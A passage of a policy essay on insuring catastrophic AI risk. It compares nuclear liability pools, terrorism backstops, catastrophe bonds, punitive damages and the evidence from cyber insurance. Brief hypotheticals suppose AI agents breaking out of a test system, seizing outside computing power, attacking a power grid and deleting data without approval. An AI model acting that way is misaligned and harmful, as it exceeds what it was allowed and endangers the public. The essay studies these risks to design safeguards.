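If damages exceed $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally. They pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident, so nobody has to estimate its probability beforehand. The maximum is about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if the money runs short:

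> industry layer: 95 × $158 million = $15.0 billion
>
> with the surcharge and the first layer: $15.8 billion + $0.5 billion = $16.3 billion

Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage to the public. American Nuclear Insurers pays $500 million, and the reactor owners pay the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. Federal rules (eCFR) limit each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year, so the owners would need two years to pay this amount and more than six to pay the full $158 million per reactor. If an owner defaults, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, may pay on its behalf, take a claim on its property and suspend its license.

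The law caps the industry's liability at the $16.3 billion total. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the government as the layer above this, but the law commits Congress only to consider further compensation and sets no money aside for it.

No US accident has reached the industry layer. The costliest, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a US accident involving three reactors at one site would have a cap of $47.8 billion, about half the Fukushima figure. Critics therefore call the cap an unjustified subsidy, while supporters reply that victims are sure to get some money and may get it sooner than through ordinary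 lawsuits.

### One accident in 400 reactor-years

A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they were assuming one serious accident, with damage to the reactor's core, in about 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The Rasmussen Report, a government-commissioned study from 1975, had estimated one in 20,000. For 95 reactors, the insurers' rate means an accident about every four years, and the official rate one about every 210 years. According to Trout, a 1992 study of actual events showed that the insurers' estimate had been closer.

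This is a success, but it does not show that insurers can calculate such risks precisely. The two estimates differ by a factor of 50, so the insurers' figure would be proportionally closer to any true rate above about 1 in 2,800. A study that infers accident rates from premiums can also mistake the insurers' margin for uncertainty for a higher estimate of the rate. The insurers may have been cautious rather than well informed. Their caution was still more useful than the official optimism, because it made the price of cover reflect a danger that the government's experts had underestimated.

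The insurers also limited what they could lose. Trout notes that they have passed less of the nuclear risk to reinsurers over time, which suggests growing confidence. However, their maximum cover is not much higher than in 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

### NEIL and INPO

The Price-Anderson Act covers harm to the public, but a damaged reactor also has to be made safe. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring owners to insure this work, currently for at least $1.06 billion per site. The only provider is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that the power companies own.

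NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body. INPO inspects plants and shares good practice among them. When one company ignored its warnings, INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*).

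A company would find it hard to leave INPO, because leaving would put its NEIL policy at risk, and the NRC requires that cover. Companies also have reasons to care about the safety of each other's plants. An accident at one could cost every owner up to $166 million per reactor, turn the public against the whole industry and bring stricter regulation. Trout cites studies that found INPO very effective, but INPO's influence is hard to separate from that of the NRC, which could close a plant.

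### What carries over to AI

Trout proposes a similar scheme for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The model's developer would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. A cap normally weakens the incentive to take care, but a judgment-proof firm's limited assets already cap what it can pay. Setting the liability cap well above those assets and making insurance compulsory therefore increases what the firm would have to pay. Trout suggests that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would make developers do less rather than take more care.

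Channeling liability to one party would make better use of insurers' limited capital. Suppose an AI agent could damage a power grid, and its developer, its deployer, a cloud provider and a security contractor each buy $2 billion of liability cover. Insurers might have to hold capital against $8 billion of limits for an accident that causes $2 billion of harm. If only the developer could be held liable, they would need to cover only the developer. But a deployer that faces no liability may give the agent more access than it should.

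The industry layer is harder to reproduce for AI. Five leading developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same $15 billion, and smaller developers might be unable to pay that much. Copies of a model also share its faults, whereas a fault in one reactor does not usually damage another at a different site. Investigators can trace a release of radiation to its source, but they may struggle to show which company's model an attacker used. The US also does not license model training, so a regulator would have no license to suspend if a developer failed to pay.

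Competition would be a bigger problem for an AI version of INPO than it was for the original. Most US power companies had regional monopolies when they founded INPO in 1979, so they lost little by sharing what they knew about safety. AI developers compete for the same customers and may treat the details of a safety failure as a commercial secret. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to a mutual, as nuclear companies have done, but this would require strict rules on what those engineers could tell their employers.

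### Compulsory insurance and firms that insure themselves

Compulsory insurance makes unwilling developers buy cover, and it prevents adverse selection because safer firms cannot leave the pool. It may still achieve little if the law is vague about what a policy must cover.

Suppose a law requires every developer to carry $100 million of liability insurance but allows exclusions. An insurer would charge $1 million a year to cover ordinary claims, and another $4 million to cover biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, because it cannot estimate how likely they are. Either the $1 million policy or the $5 million policy would satisfy the law, so most developers would buy the cheaper one, and an insurer that insisted on including catastrophes would lose customers. Trout therefore considers it almost certain that insurers will exclude such risks unless the law forbids it.

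Trout prefers to require insurance only of the few developers at the frontier, and only for named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong credit rating, and the policy could not exclude the extreme risks that insurers usually exclude, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects a few of them to sell cover of a few hundred million dollars for 6% to 10% of the limit a year. At those rates, a $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, at least 27 times the average premium for the same limit at a nuclear site with one reactor. He thinks insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

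The government would therefore have to help create an insurer. Trout wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them and could draw on their expertise. If they failed to agree, the government could set up a joint underwriting association, a pool that insurers must join. He expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and spend less on preventing losses, and he hopes the prospect will persuade developers to cooperate.

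A mutual of five developers would be very small, though. If each has an independent 1% annual chance of a $2 billion loss, the expected total is $100 million a year, or $20 million per member. But the members would have no claims in 95% of years and claims of at least $2 billion in the other 5%. They would need 20 years of contributions to cover one claim. Until then, they would depend on reinsurance, or each would have to contribute up to $400 million after a loss. Such a mutual could improve safety, but it would provide little of the risk pooling that makes ordinary insurance cheap.

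The largest firms would probably prefer to insure themselves. Many corporations own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive saves the parent an outside insurer's profit margin, gives it direct access to reinsurers and lets it disclose less. Trout expects companies such as Microsoft and Google DeepMind to use captives if the law allows it. The premium and the loss would stay within the same corporate group, and no outside insurer would question how the company tests its models. This would leave smaller developers to share an even smaller pool.

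Trout would ban captives that cover only their parent, but the nuclear statute, reproduced by OpenJurist, allows self-insurance as one way to meet the first-layer requirement. Every large reactor must still take part in the industry layer. There is also a reasonable case for allowing captives, since a firm that can pay for its own accidents already has a financial reason to prevent them. The case for a ban is stronger if executives underestimate catastrophes or neglect them while competing for customers, as Trout believes they do.

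### An AI catastrophe bond

Investors have far more capital than insurers. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that AI developers use this capital by issuing catastrophe bonds, which already help to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. The developer would issue the bond through a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the money. Investors buy the bond, and the vehicle keeps their payments in safe assets as collateral. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon. If no catastrophe occurs before the bond ends, the investors get their money back. If an event meets the bond's definition of a catastrophe, called the trigger, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage.

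The money is already in the vehicle when the catastrophe happens, so a payout does not depend on the developer's finances. Investors ask for a high return in exchange. Reti and Weil assume that they would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, because the risk is new and poorly understood:

> coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

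If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support about $350 million to $500 million of catastrophe bond collateral. With $500 million of collateral, developers would pay five times the expected losses of $10 million a year. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, depending partly on whether regulators make the bonds compulsory. Even $5 billion would be a tenth of the $50 billion threshold for a societal-scale loss.

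They propose rewarding safety through a surcharge that depends on an independent index of each developer's practices. No such index exists yet, although several organizations already evaluate models for dangerous capabilities. Reti's company, Exona Lab, works on measuring AI risk, so it could benefit from demand for such an index.

Defining the trigger is the hardest part of designing a catastrophe bond for AI risks. Suppose a developer's agents shut down a power grid and cause $3 billion of damage. A bond that pays when a court awards damages would closely match the developer's liability, but victims might wait years. A bond with a parametric trigger, which is based on a measurable event, would pay sooner. But if that event were agents seizing $10 million of outside computing power, the bond would pay nothing when agents attacked the grid from the developer's own machines, and would pay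 in full if they seized the computing power but did no harm with it.

A third kind of trigger releases the money when AI-related losses across the whole industry exceed a set amount. Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible, but someone must still decide which losses AI caused. Careful developers may also help pay for losses caused by careless ones. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a measured technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court ruling would release it. This would keep the money safe but would not get it to victims any sooner.

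Independent weather stations can measure the wind for a hurricane bond, but much of the evidence for an AI bond would be in the developer's own logs, and the developer has a financial interest in whether the bond pays. Some payout conditions are hard to define even with full access to the logs. For example, one reader of the essay asked whether an AI controls money held in the name of a person who follows its instructions.

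Investors also have reason to hesitate because their shares in AI companies would probably fall when the bond lost money. Reti and Weil reply that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. They also argue that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk is greater than developers or regulators assume. But it might equally mean that investors could not work out what would trigger a payout.

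### The state as insurer of last resort

Before September 11, 2001, US insurers typically included terrorism cover in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion in 2001 dollars. Trout reports that the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold.

Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, and the government shares the largest losses with insurers. Under a 2019 extension that runs to the end of 2027, each insurer pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines, plus 20% of anything above that. The government pays the other 80%, within an overall limit of $100 billion a year. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would therefore pay $400 million, and the government would pay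 $800 million.

The government charges nothing upfront for this promise, though it can recover money afterward through a surcharge on policyholders. It therefore doesn't need to estimate the probability of an attack. But premiums exclude the government's share of the expected loss, so owners save less on them by making their buildings safer.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a layered scheme for AI, in which the private sector pays first and the government covers losses above a set limit. Insurers would be less likely to withdraw suddenly after a disaster if they knew the most they could lose. In return, the government could demand better security, more transparency and contributions to a public fund. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* similarly assigns ordinary harm caused by agents to private insurance, and shocks that hit many customers at once to a public or pooled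 layer.

The usual objection to state backstops is that developers would keep the profits while taxpayers bore the losses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that state support could create moral hazard and even encourage a race to the bottom in AI regulation. It finds few scholars who favor full state underwriting, except where the government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

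Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, replies that taxpayers already bear this risk, because no government can credibly promise to abandon the victims of a major disaster or let a critical industry collapse. He proposes that the government charge AI developers for this protection in advance, with a fee for each training run above a certain level of computing power. The fee would depend on the probability and size of the disasters the model might cause. By contrast, the government's former fees for nuclear plants depended only on their maximum power, so they gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely.

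A government agency would estimate the harm from each type of disaster, and a regular survey of experts, including developers, would estimate the probabilities. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say, and an answer earns more if it turns out to be surprisingly common. Suppose 30% of experts say that a disaster is more likely than 1 in 1,000, although respondents had predicted on average that only 20% would. The two possible answers score

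> more likely: ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41
>
> less likely: ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13

The reasoning is that people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do. Respondents then do best by answering honestly, provided that enough of the others do too. A developer would still want to understate the risk to lower its fee. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, and ensuring that independent experts outnumber developers.

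He would also use the fees to support safety research, through a formula that favors projects with several private backers:

> total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²

Each c is one developer's contribution. If five developers give a project $1 million each, it receives $25 million, of which $20 million is public money. If a single developer gives $5 million, the project receives no public money. Developers could abuse the formula by funding one another's projects, so the government would need rules against collusion.

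The fee could influence developers even where compensation is impossible, as with human extinction, because they would have to pay for the risk before training the model. But the experts surveyed could report their beliefs honestly and still be wrong. If they settle on 1 in 10,000 when the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the fee will be ten times too low. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

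### Punitive damages for near misses

In his 2024 article *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposed using the courts instead. As Weil and colleagues summarize the idea, if an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, and the failure came close to a catastrophe that nobody could pay for, the court should add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe.

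Suppose a developer's agent has a 5% chance of breaking out of a test system and causing $50 million of damage. The same weakness creates a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which would bankrupt the developer. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. To make the developer bear that cost, a court would have to award, each time the smaller accident occurs,

> punitive damages = (0.01% × $1 trillion) / 5% = $2 billion

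Suppose a $30 million precaution would halve both probabilities. Without punitive damages, it would save the developer only $1.25 million in expected compensation, plus a negligible amount from the lower chance of bankruptcy. With punitive damages, it would save the developer 2.5% of $2.05 billion, or about $51 million, which equals the precaution's expected benefit to society. Because this exceeds the $30 million cost, the developer would take the precaution.

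The result depends on both accidents having the same cause. A filter that halved the chance of the smaller accident but did nothing about the catastrophe would save the developer the same $51 million, but society would gain only $1.25 million. A safeguard that worked only against the catastrophe would save the developer almost nothing unless the court recognized its value and reduced the award.

Trout makes four objections to using punitive damages to address uninsurable risks. Doing so would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small accidents that reliably indicate an uninsurable risk may be hard to find. Courts would be inconsistent in estimating how strongly an accident indicates such a risk, and they would lack much of the relevant information. Finally, the signal to developers would be so unclear that they might spend the money on lawyers instead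 of safety.

The punitive award in the example is 40 times the compensation, which raises a serious constitutional objection. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The chance of catastrophe is also hard to estimate, and the award depends on it. A jury that put the chance at 0.001% would award $200 million, while one that put it at 0.1% would award $20 billion.

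Weil's other proposals answer part of this. He also wants to make liability insurance compulsory for training and deploying advanced AI systems, and Weil and colleagues expect insurers to invest in evaluations and other ways to estimate catastrophic risk if either proposal becomes law. Specialists would then set the developer's premium in advance, which is a clearer signal than the possibility of a huge award. Some states, including California and New York, do not allow insurance against punitive damages, so they would have to change their law first. The bond that Weil later proposed with Reti would also charge developers before any harm occurs. Neither compulsory insurance nor the bond solves the constitutional problem or makes informative near misses easier to find.

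Trout's fee and Weil's damages both depend on the 0.01% in the example, and nobody knows the true figure. A panel of experts seems likely to estimate it better than a jury would. But under Weil's approach, a court can examine a real failure, with its logs and witnesses, while the experts would be judging a model that a developer has not yet trained.

### Adoption by late 2026

Several of these arrangements are already law for other risks. In 2024 Congress extended the government's authority to cover new reactors under the Price-Anderson Act to the end of 2065. Insurance is also compulsory for one AI product, self-driving cars, which companies can test on California's public roads only if they show $5 million of insurance, a bond for that amount or the ability to insure themselves. That $5 million is enough for most crashes but far too little for a catastrophe.

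The plans for frontier developers had not advanced as far. Trout wrote in December 2025 that existing policies fell far short of the cover he wanted to make compulsory. In January 2026, Reti and Weil presented AI catastrophe bonds as something developers could create, and in July *Underwriting the Agent Economy* was still arguing for a government backstop.

Congress created the terrorism backstop only after an attack, and the NRC required clean-up insurance only after Three Mile Island. But the Price-Anderson Act came before any major US accident because power companies would not build reactors without it. AI developers are already building models without catastrophe cover, so they have much less reason to ask for a similar law.

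## Moral hazard and whether insurance makes firms safer

Insurance makes a firm less careful, an effect called moral hazard, but the insurer now bears the losses and can use prices, conditions and inspections to prevent them. Trout calls it a net regulatory effect when the insurer's efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Both effects are measured against how careful the same firm would be without insurance, when only liability law, competition and its own interests guide it.

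In the earlier example, a software firm's $8,000 confirmation step cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million database loss from 2% to 0.5%, preventing $15,000 of expected loss. If the firm is strictly liable, can pay the $1 million and has no insurance, it will install the step. If it has full cover at a fixed price, the step saves it nothing, so it leaves the step out and expected harm is $15,000 a year higher than it would be with the step.

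For a start-up with only $300,000 to lose, the step saves an expected $4,500 a year (1.5% of $300,000), so without insurance the start-up skips it. If a customer then requires the start-up to carry $1 million of liability cover, the insurer can offer a $10,000 discount for taking the step and still keep $5,000 of the saving in expected claims. The start-up then takes the step, so insurance has made it safer. The same discount would persuade the wealthy firm too, but would only restore the care it took before it was insured. Insurance can therefore make firms safer than they were without it only if they were taking too little care.

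A customer insists that a start-up carry insurance because the start-up could owe it damages. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, argues that insurance is unlikely to make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless the law also makes them liable for that harm.

### The levers and the information they need

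| Lever | Effect on the firm | What the insurer must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Deductible or shared loss | It pays part of every loss | Only the size of the loss |
| Price differences | Safer firms pay less | Something that predicts losses, measured at each firm |
| Minimum controls | It gets no cover without them | Which controls work, and whether the firm has them running |
| Audits and monitoring | It has to correct faults during the policy | The firm's systems, throughout the year |
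| Refusal of cover | It has to stop, change or carry the risk itself | That the risk is worse than the price allows |
| Refusal of a claim | It loses its cover if it broke the policy's terms | What the firm did before the loss |
| Research and safety ratings | It can buy or build safer products | The causes of losses across many firms |

Deductibles require the least information but are a weak substitute for the other levers. A deductible would have to be at least $8,000 / 1.5%, or about $533,000, to make the wealthy software firm install the confirmation step, and that is more than half the loss. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that a deductible is an absence of insurance. Trout replies that even small deductibles can change behavior more than such arithmetic suggests.

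Price differences can work well when the insurer can measure care directly. Some car insurers offer drivers the chance of a discount if they let a device record how they drive. Trout cites a US study in which safer drivers were more likely to accept the device, and those who accepted it then became 30% safer still. An insurer that looked only at the monitored drivers' accident rate would overestimate the effect of monitoring, because those drivers tended to be safer to begin with.

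An insurer can refuse cover without knowing much about a firm's risks, but refusal gives the firm little guidance on how to reduce them. CSIS describes US insurers as "regulating by withdrawal", because they exclude AI losses instead of setting standards that a business could meet. A deployer whose policy excludes all generative AI cannot regain cover by adding a safeguard. If the insurer refuses only agents that can delete data without approval, the deployer knows what to change.

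### The case against relying on insurers

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand cyber insurance. The government and many companies hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, charge lower premiums to firms that used them, and update their requirements every year, faster than any regulator could. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff argue that insurers did not do this, and that AI insurance will probably disappoint for the same reasons.

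They expect firms facing more liability to buy more liability insurance. The threat of a lawsuit then affects a firm mostly through its premium and policy conditions, so liability makes AI safer only if insurers reward safety. They give four reasons to doubt that insurers will.

Insurers lack data on AI losses, partly because firms have little reason to publicize their AI failures and are not legally required to report most of them. If a criminal uses an AI model to find and exploit a software flaw, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Attackers also change their methods, so last year's losses are a poor guide to next year's. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are frequent and hard to hide. They also accept that many AI losses are accidents, with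 no attacker adapting to defenses, although the technology itself changes quickly.

Insurers also struggle to assess individual firms. Cyber insurers have relied on long questionnaires, and a company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. Most insurers lack the staff to inspect an AI system in depth, and customers and brokers resist intrusive checks. Most cyber insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry. If two clinics have the same revenue and only one tests its scan-reading software every month, both pay the same premium, and the careful clinic recovers none of the cost of its tests.

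Even an insurer with full access might not know what to require. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on how to secure AI systems. They cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those companies had no access controls for their AI systems. This suggests that many firms neglect a basic precaution that insurers could obviously ask for. It does not show how much access controls help, because that also depends on how many of the companies without a breach lacked them.

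Their last reason is catastrophic risk. One failure could affect many customers, so insurers exclude some losses and limit how much cover they sell. This reason supports a weaker conclusion than the others do. An insurer that excludes a catastrophe has no reason to help prevent it, but the exclusion creates no moral hazard either, because the firm keeps the incentives it had before.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers will help AI companies limit their liability without doing much to reduce the underlying risk. They want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests before harm occurs, and they concede that regulators will face many of the same difficulties as insurers.

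The argument's premise is weakest for the largest developers, because they cannot buy enough insurance to cover most of their liability. Wolff herself writes in Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money for lawsuits, and that Anthropic is reportedly paying part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. A company that pays claims from its own funds still has a direct financial reason to avoid lawsuits, whatever its insurer charges.

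### Trout's reply

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) accepts that AI changes too fast for insurers to set prices from past claims, as they ordinarily do. His main reply is that insurers can reduce harm without accurately pricing each firm's precautions. Trout did the research before he joined AIUC.

A premium based on revenue or industry still rises with the scale of the business. Suppose an insurer charges 0.1% of revenue, and a company's new AI agents would increase its sales from $20 million to $40 million. The premium would rise from $20,000 to $40,000, and the company would have to consider that cost before deploying the agents. Trout argues that crude premiums can therefore slow an industry that is expanding too quickly, even if they don't give firms a reason to adopt any particular safeguard.

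This works only if the insurer measures the right activity. A company that replaces its call center with AI agents may multiply its AI risk without increasing its sales, and its premium would stay at $20,000. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that premiums track both a customer's revenue and how much it uses AI. Revenue is a much better measure for a company that sells access to a foundation model, since most of that revenue comes from use of the model.

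Trout also points out that insurers can make a safeguard a condition of cover, which requires them to know that it works but not exactly how much it is worth. He says cyber insurers have also begun to solve the problem of assessment by continuously scanning customers' systems for weaknesses, partly with information from cloud providers, instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire.

Trout's other reply is that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable foundation models, take too little care even without insurance. They are racing for a market that may be worth trillions of dollars, and their founders tend to be optimistic. If one of them pays for safety research, its competitors get much of the benefit, and if one causes a disaster, the public may turn against them all. Trout compares an insurer to a company that covers most of the houses in a neighborhood. Each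 homeowner ignores the danger that a fire will spread next door, but the insurer would have to pay for those houses as well.

### Frontier developers and ordinary deployers

Trout's longer paper, from December 2025, argues that insurance is likely to reduce harm only when firms would otherwise take too little care and insurers have both the means and enough financial reason to correct this. These conditions give different results for the two kinds of AI firm.

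| Condition | Frontier developer | Ordinary deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Care is too low without insurance | Likely for catastrophes | Less likely, since dissatisfied customers can leave |
| Each policy justifies close inspection | Yes, if limits are very high | Rarely |
| The insurer has specialist knowledge | Only if developers share theirs | Possible, through firms such as AIUC and Armilla |
| Insurers will cover the worst risks | No, unless the law intervenes | Partly, with exclusions and low limits |

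Trout expects insurance to improve safety least when a product harms the customer who bought it. A bank whose support agent gives wrong answers will lose customers, and the vendor that supplied the agent may lose the contract. If criminals use a developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never have dealt with the developer, so it cannot punish the developer by switching to a competitor. Market pressure is weakest in such cases, so an insurer has more room to improve safety.

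Inspections are expensive, so they are easier for insurers to justify on large policies. Trout puts typical annual cyber premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit. At 0.5%, a policy with a $1 million limit brings in $5,000 a year, and one with a $100 million limit brings in $500,000. A $50,000 technical audit would cost ten times the smaller premium but only a tenth of the larger one. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

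Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. In some that Trout cites, cover for frequent, minor pollution made firms less careful, or at best slightly more careful. Cover for rare, severe pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm. But a leaking tank is a familiar kind of accident, and an inspector can check it for corrosion. Inspecting a new foundation model for dangerous behavior is harder, and much of the expertise is inside the companies the insurer would inspect.

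Trout does not expect the existing insurance market to make frontier developers safer. He predicts that insurance would do so if a law required them to insure against named catastrophes through a specialized insurer, preferably one they own together. Schwarcz and Wolff assess the insurance that firms would probably buy without such a law, so the two positions are closer than they appear. Trout also notes that Schwarcz, in earlier work with Abraham, accepted that specialized insurers can be effective at reducing losses. The remaining dispute is whether a government that could pass Trout's law would do better to regulate the developers directly.

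The most promising way for insurance to make vendors and deployers safer is through their contracts with customers. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims, and within months other large companies made similar promises. Trout, Dattani and Kvist report in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that smaller vendors bought insurance so that they could make comparable promises. An insurer can then demand safeguards, and the vendor has to comply to win the contract. All three writers work or consult for AIUC, which sells this service. Their account is plausible, but the customers in it were already demanding assurance, so some vendors would probably have added safeguards without an insurer.

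### The cyber record

Both sides cite cyber insurance, which is the closest test of their positions. Insurers commonly judge their pricing by the loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums. According to Trout, they usually aim for 40% to 60%, and a ratio above 90% suggests that the price was too low or that claims were unexpectedly high. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks, US cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4%. Trout takes this as evidence that they were pricing large attacks fairly well.

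That inference is weaker than it looks. He estimates the insured losses from NotPetya at $3 billion, and Merck's claim, mainly under property policies, equaled almost half of that. The cyber loss ratio is therefore weak evidence of whether insurers had foreseen the attack.

Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, then caught cyber insurers unprepared. Schwarcz and Wolff date the sudden rise in claims to 2019 and 2020, and write that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout dates the rise in loss ratios to 2020 and 2021 and blames the pandemic, which insurers had not foreseen. He notes that loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels. The pandemic may well explain much of the increase, but not the part that Schwarcz and Wolff date to 2019.

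A low loss ratio does not show that insurance prevented any attacks. An insurer that pays $70 million in claims on $100 million of premiums has a loss ratio of 70%. If it doubles its prices and keeps the same customers and claims, the ratio falls to 35%, but the customers are no safer. Trout acknowledges that aggregate figures are of little use for judging how well insurers price individual firms, and that exclusions also helped to keep cyber insurance profitable.

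The best evidence that insurers make firms safer is the spread of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, in addition to a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* traces its wide adoption to insurers' worries in the 2010s that they could not assess the risk of cyber attacks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could have spread such controls sooner and limited the surge in ransomware if reinsurers and supervisors had pressed for minimum requirements earlier. On this account, insurers demanded the control widely only after they had lost money. Neither source estimates how many attacks the requirement prevented. Others also recommended multi-factor authentication, so insurers can take credit for speeding its adoption but not for all of its benefit.

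Insurers sometimes put legal protection ahead of learning from attacks. After an attack, many supply a lawyer to oversee the technical investigation, partly so that opponents in a lawsuit cannot obtain its findings. Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that this happens, and adds that some of these lawyers have kept investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, which may then leave the same weakness in place. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers' claims records can also omit which safeguards the victim had. Insurers that limit their liability this way lose evidence they need to choose better controls.

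Such tactics are most useful under a negligence rule, because a firm can lose its case over a written finding that it ignored a known weakness. Trout therefore favors disclosure laws and, for catastrophes, liability without proof of fault. Firms would then gain more from spending on safeguards than on lawyers, though they would still need lawyers for disputes over what caused a loss and how large it was.

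Wolff's later article in Tufts Now is somewhat more favorable to insurers. She writes that as cyber incidents became more common and data improved, insurers could give better advice on protecting systems. She still expects AI to be harder, but thinks disclosure rules could widen the range of AI risks that insurers can price and manage.

### Anesthesia and car safety

US anesthesiologists faced rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s. Their professional society and malpractice insurers responded by creating the Closed Claims Project, which collects insurers' confidential files on finished claims, analyzes why patients were harmed and recommends safer practices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that anesthesiologists who adopted these practices received premium reductions of 15% to 25%.

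Patient mortality fell from 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 two decades later. The share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%, so the number of these severe claims per 100 milder ones fell by 63%, from 127 to 47. This is smaller than the 90% fall in mortality, perhaps because milder claims also became rarer. Premiums fell relative to those of other physicians even though the average payment per paid claim rose, which also suggests fewer claims to pay.

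Insurers deserve part of the credit for these gains, but the report does not estimate how much. It says experts widely regard the work of the project and of doctor-owned insurers as a major cause. During the same period, hospitals adopted devices that warn when a patient's oxygen level is falling, and doctors gained better drugs and training. Doctors also helped develop the new practices. The insurers' most distinctive contributions were the discounts and the files, which showed patterns of rare accidents that no single hospital would have seen.

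Trout and colleagues recount that US insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, almost ten years before the federal government acted on vehicle safety. The institute tests cars and publishes crash ratings, and it has lobbied for compulsory airbags. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the risk of death or serious injury in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and attributes much of this to design changes that the ratings prompted. Federal safety standards were also rising, so even the improvement credited to the ratings was not entirely independent of government.

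The report also says the institute contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Much of that fall happened too early for the institute to have caused it. US road deaths were about 24 per 100 million miles in 1921, 5 in 1960 and 1.5 in 2000, according to federal statistics. Better roads, seat belts, emergency medicine and laws against drunk driving all contributed to the later decline.

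The anesthesia project and the highway institute avoided one of the main obstacles that Schwarcz and Wolff describe. The institute tested each car model once, so it did not have to assess each driver's care. It published the results, which let buyers choose safer cars and gave manufacturers a reason to redesign the others. A similar body could test a widely used AI agent once for all its deployers. It would have to repeat the test much more often, because a vendor can change an agent's model overnight, whereas a car's structure stays the same after the sale. AI agents would also be harder to study than anesthesia, a fairly uniform activity with unmistakable injuries, because they do many kinds of work and can fail without anyone noticing.

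*Underwriting the Agent Economy* presents these cases, along with NEIL and INPO in nuclear power, as examples of what is possible, not as predictions. It selected cases in which insurers succeeded, so the examples show that insurers can help reduce harm under favorable conditions, but not how often they do so.

### Why competition can weaken safety requirements

Suppose an insurer spends $25,000 testing a deployer's agent and helping to fix it, which cuts expected claims from $20,000 to $10,000 a year. The insurer recovers its money in two and a half years if the customer stays and the premium does not fall. But the policy lasts only one year, and at renewal a competitor that spent nothing on testing can offer the now safer customer a lower price. If the customer switches, the first insurer loses $15,000 on the work, even though the work would save society more than it cost within three years.

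Customers can also choose the insurer with the least demanding assessment. At the same price, a company may prefer an insurer that accepts a questionnaire to one that wants a week of access to its AI agents. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers keep their assessments light for this reason. In a new market, insurers may also deliberately charge too little, because each customer they win brings them claims data.

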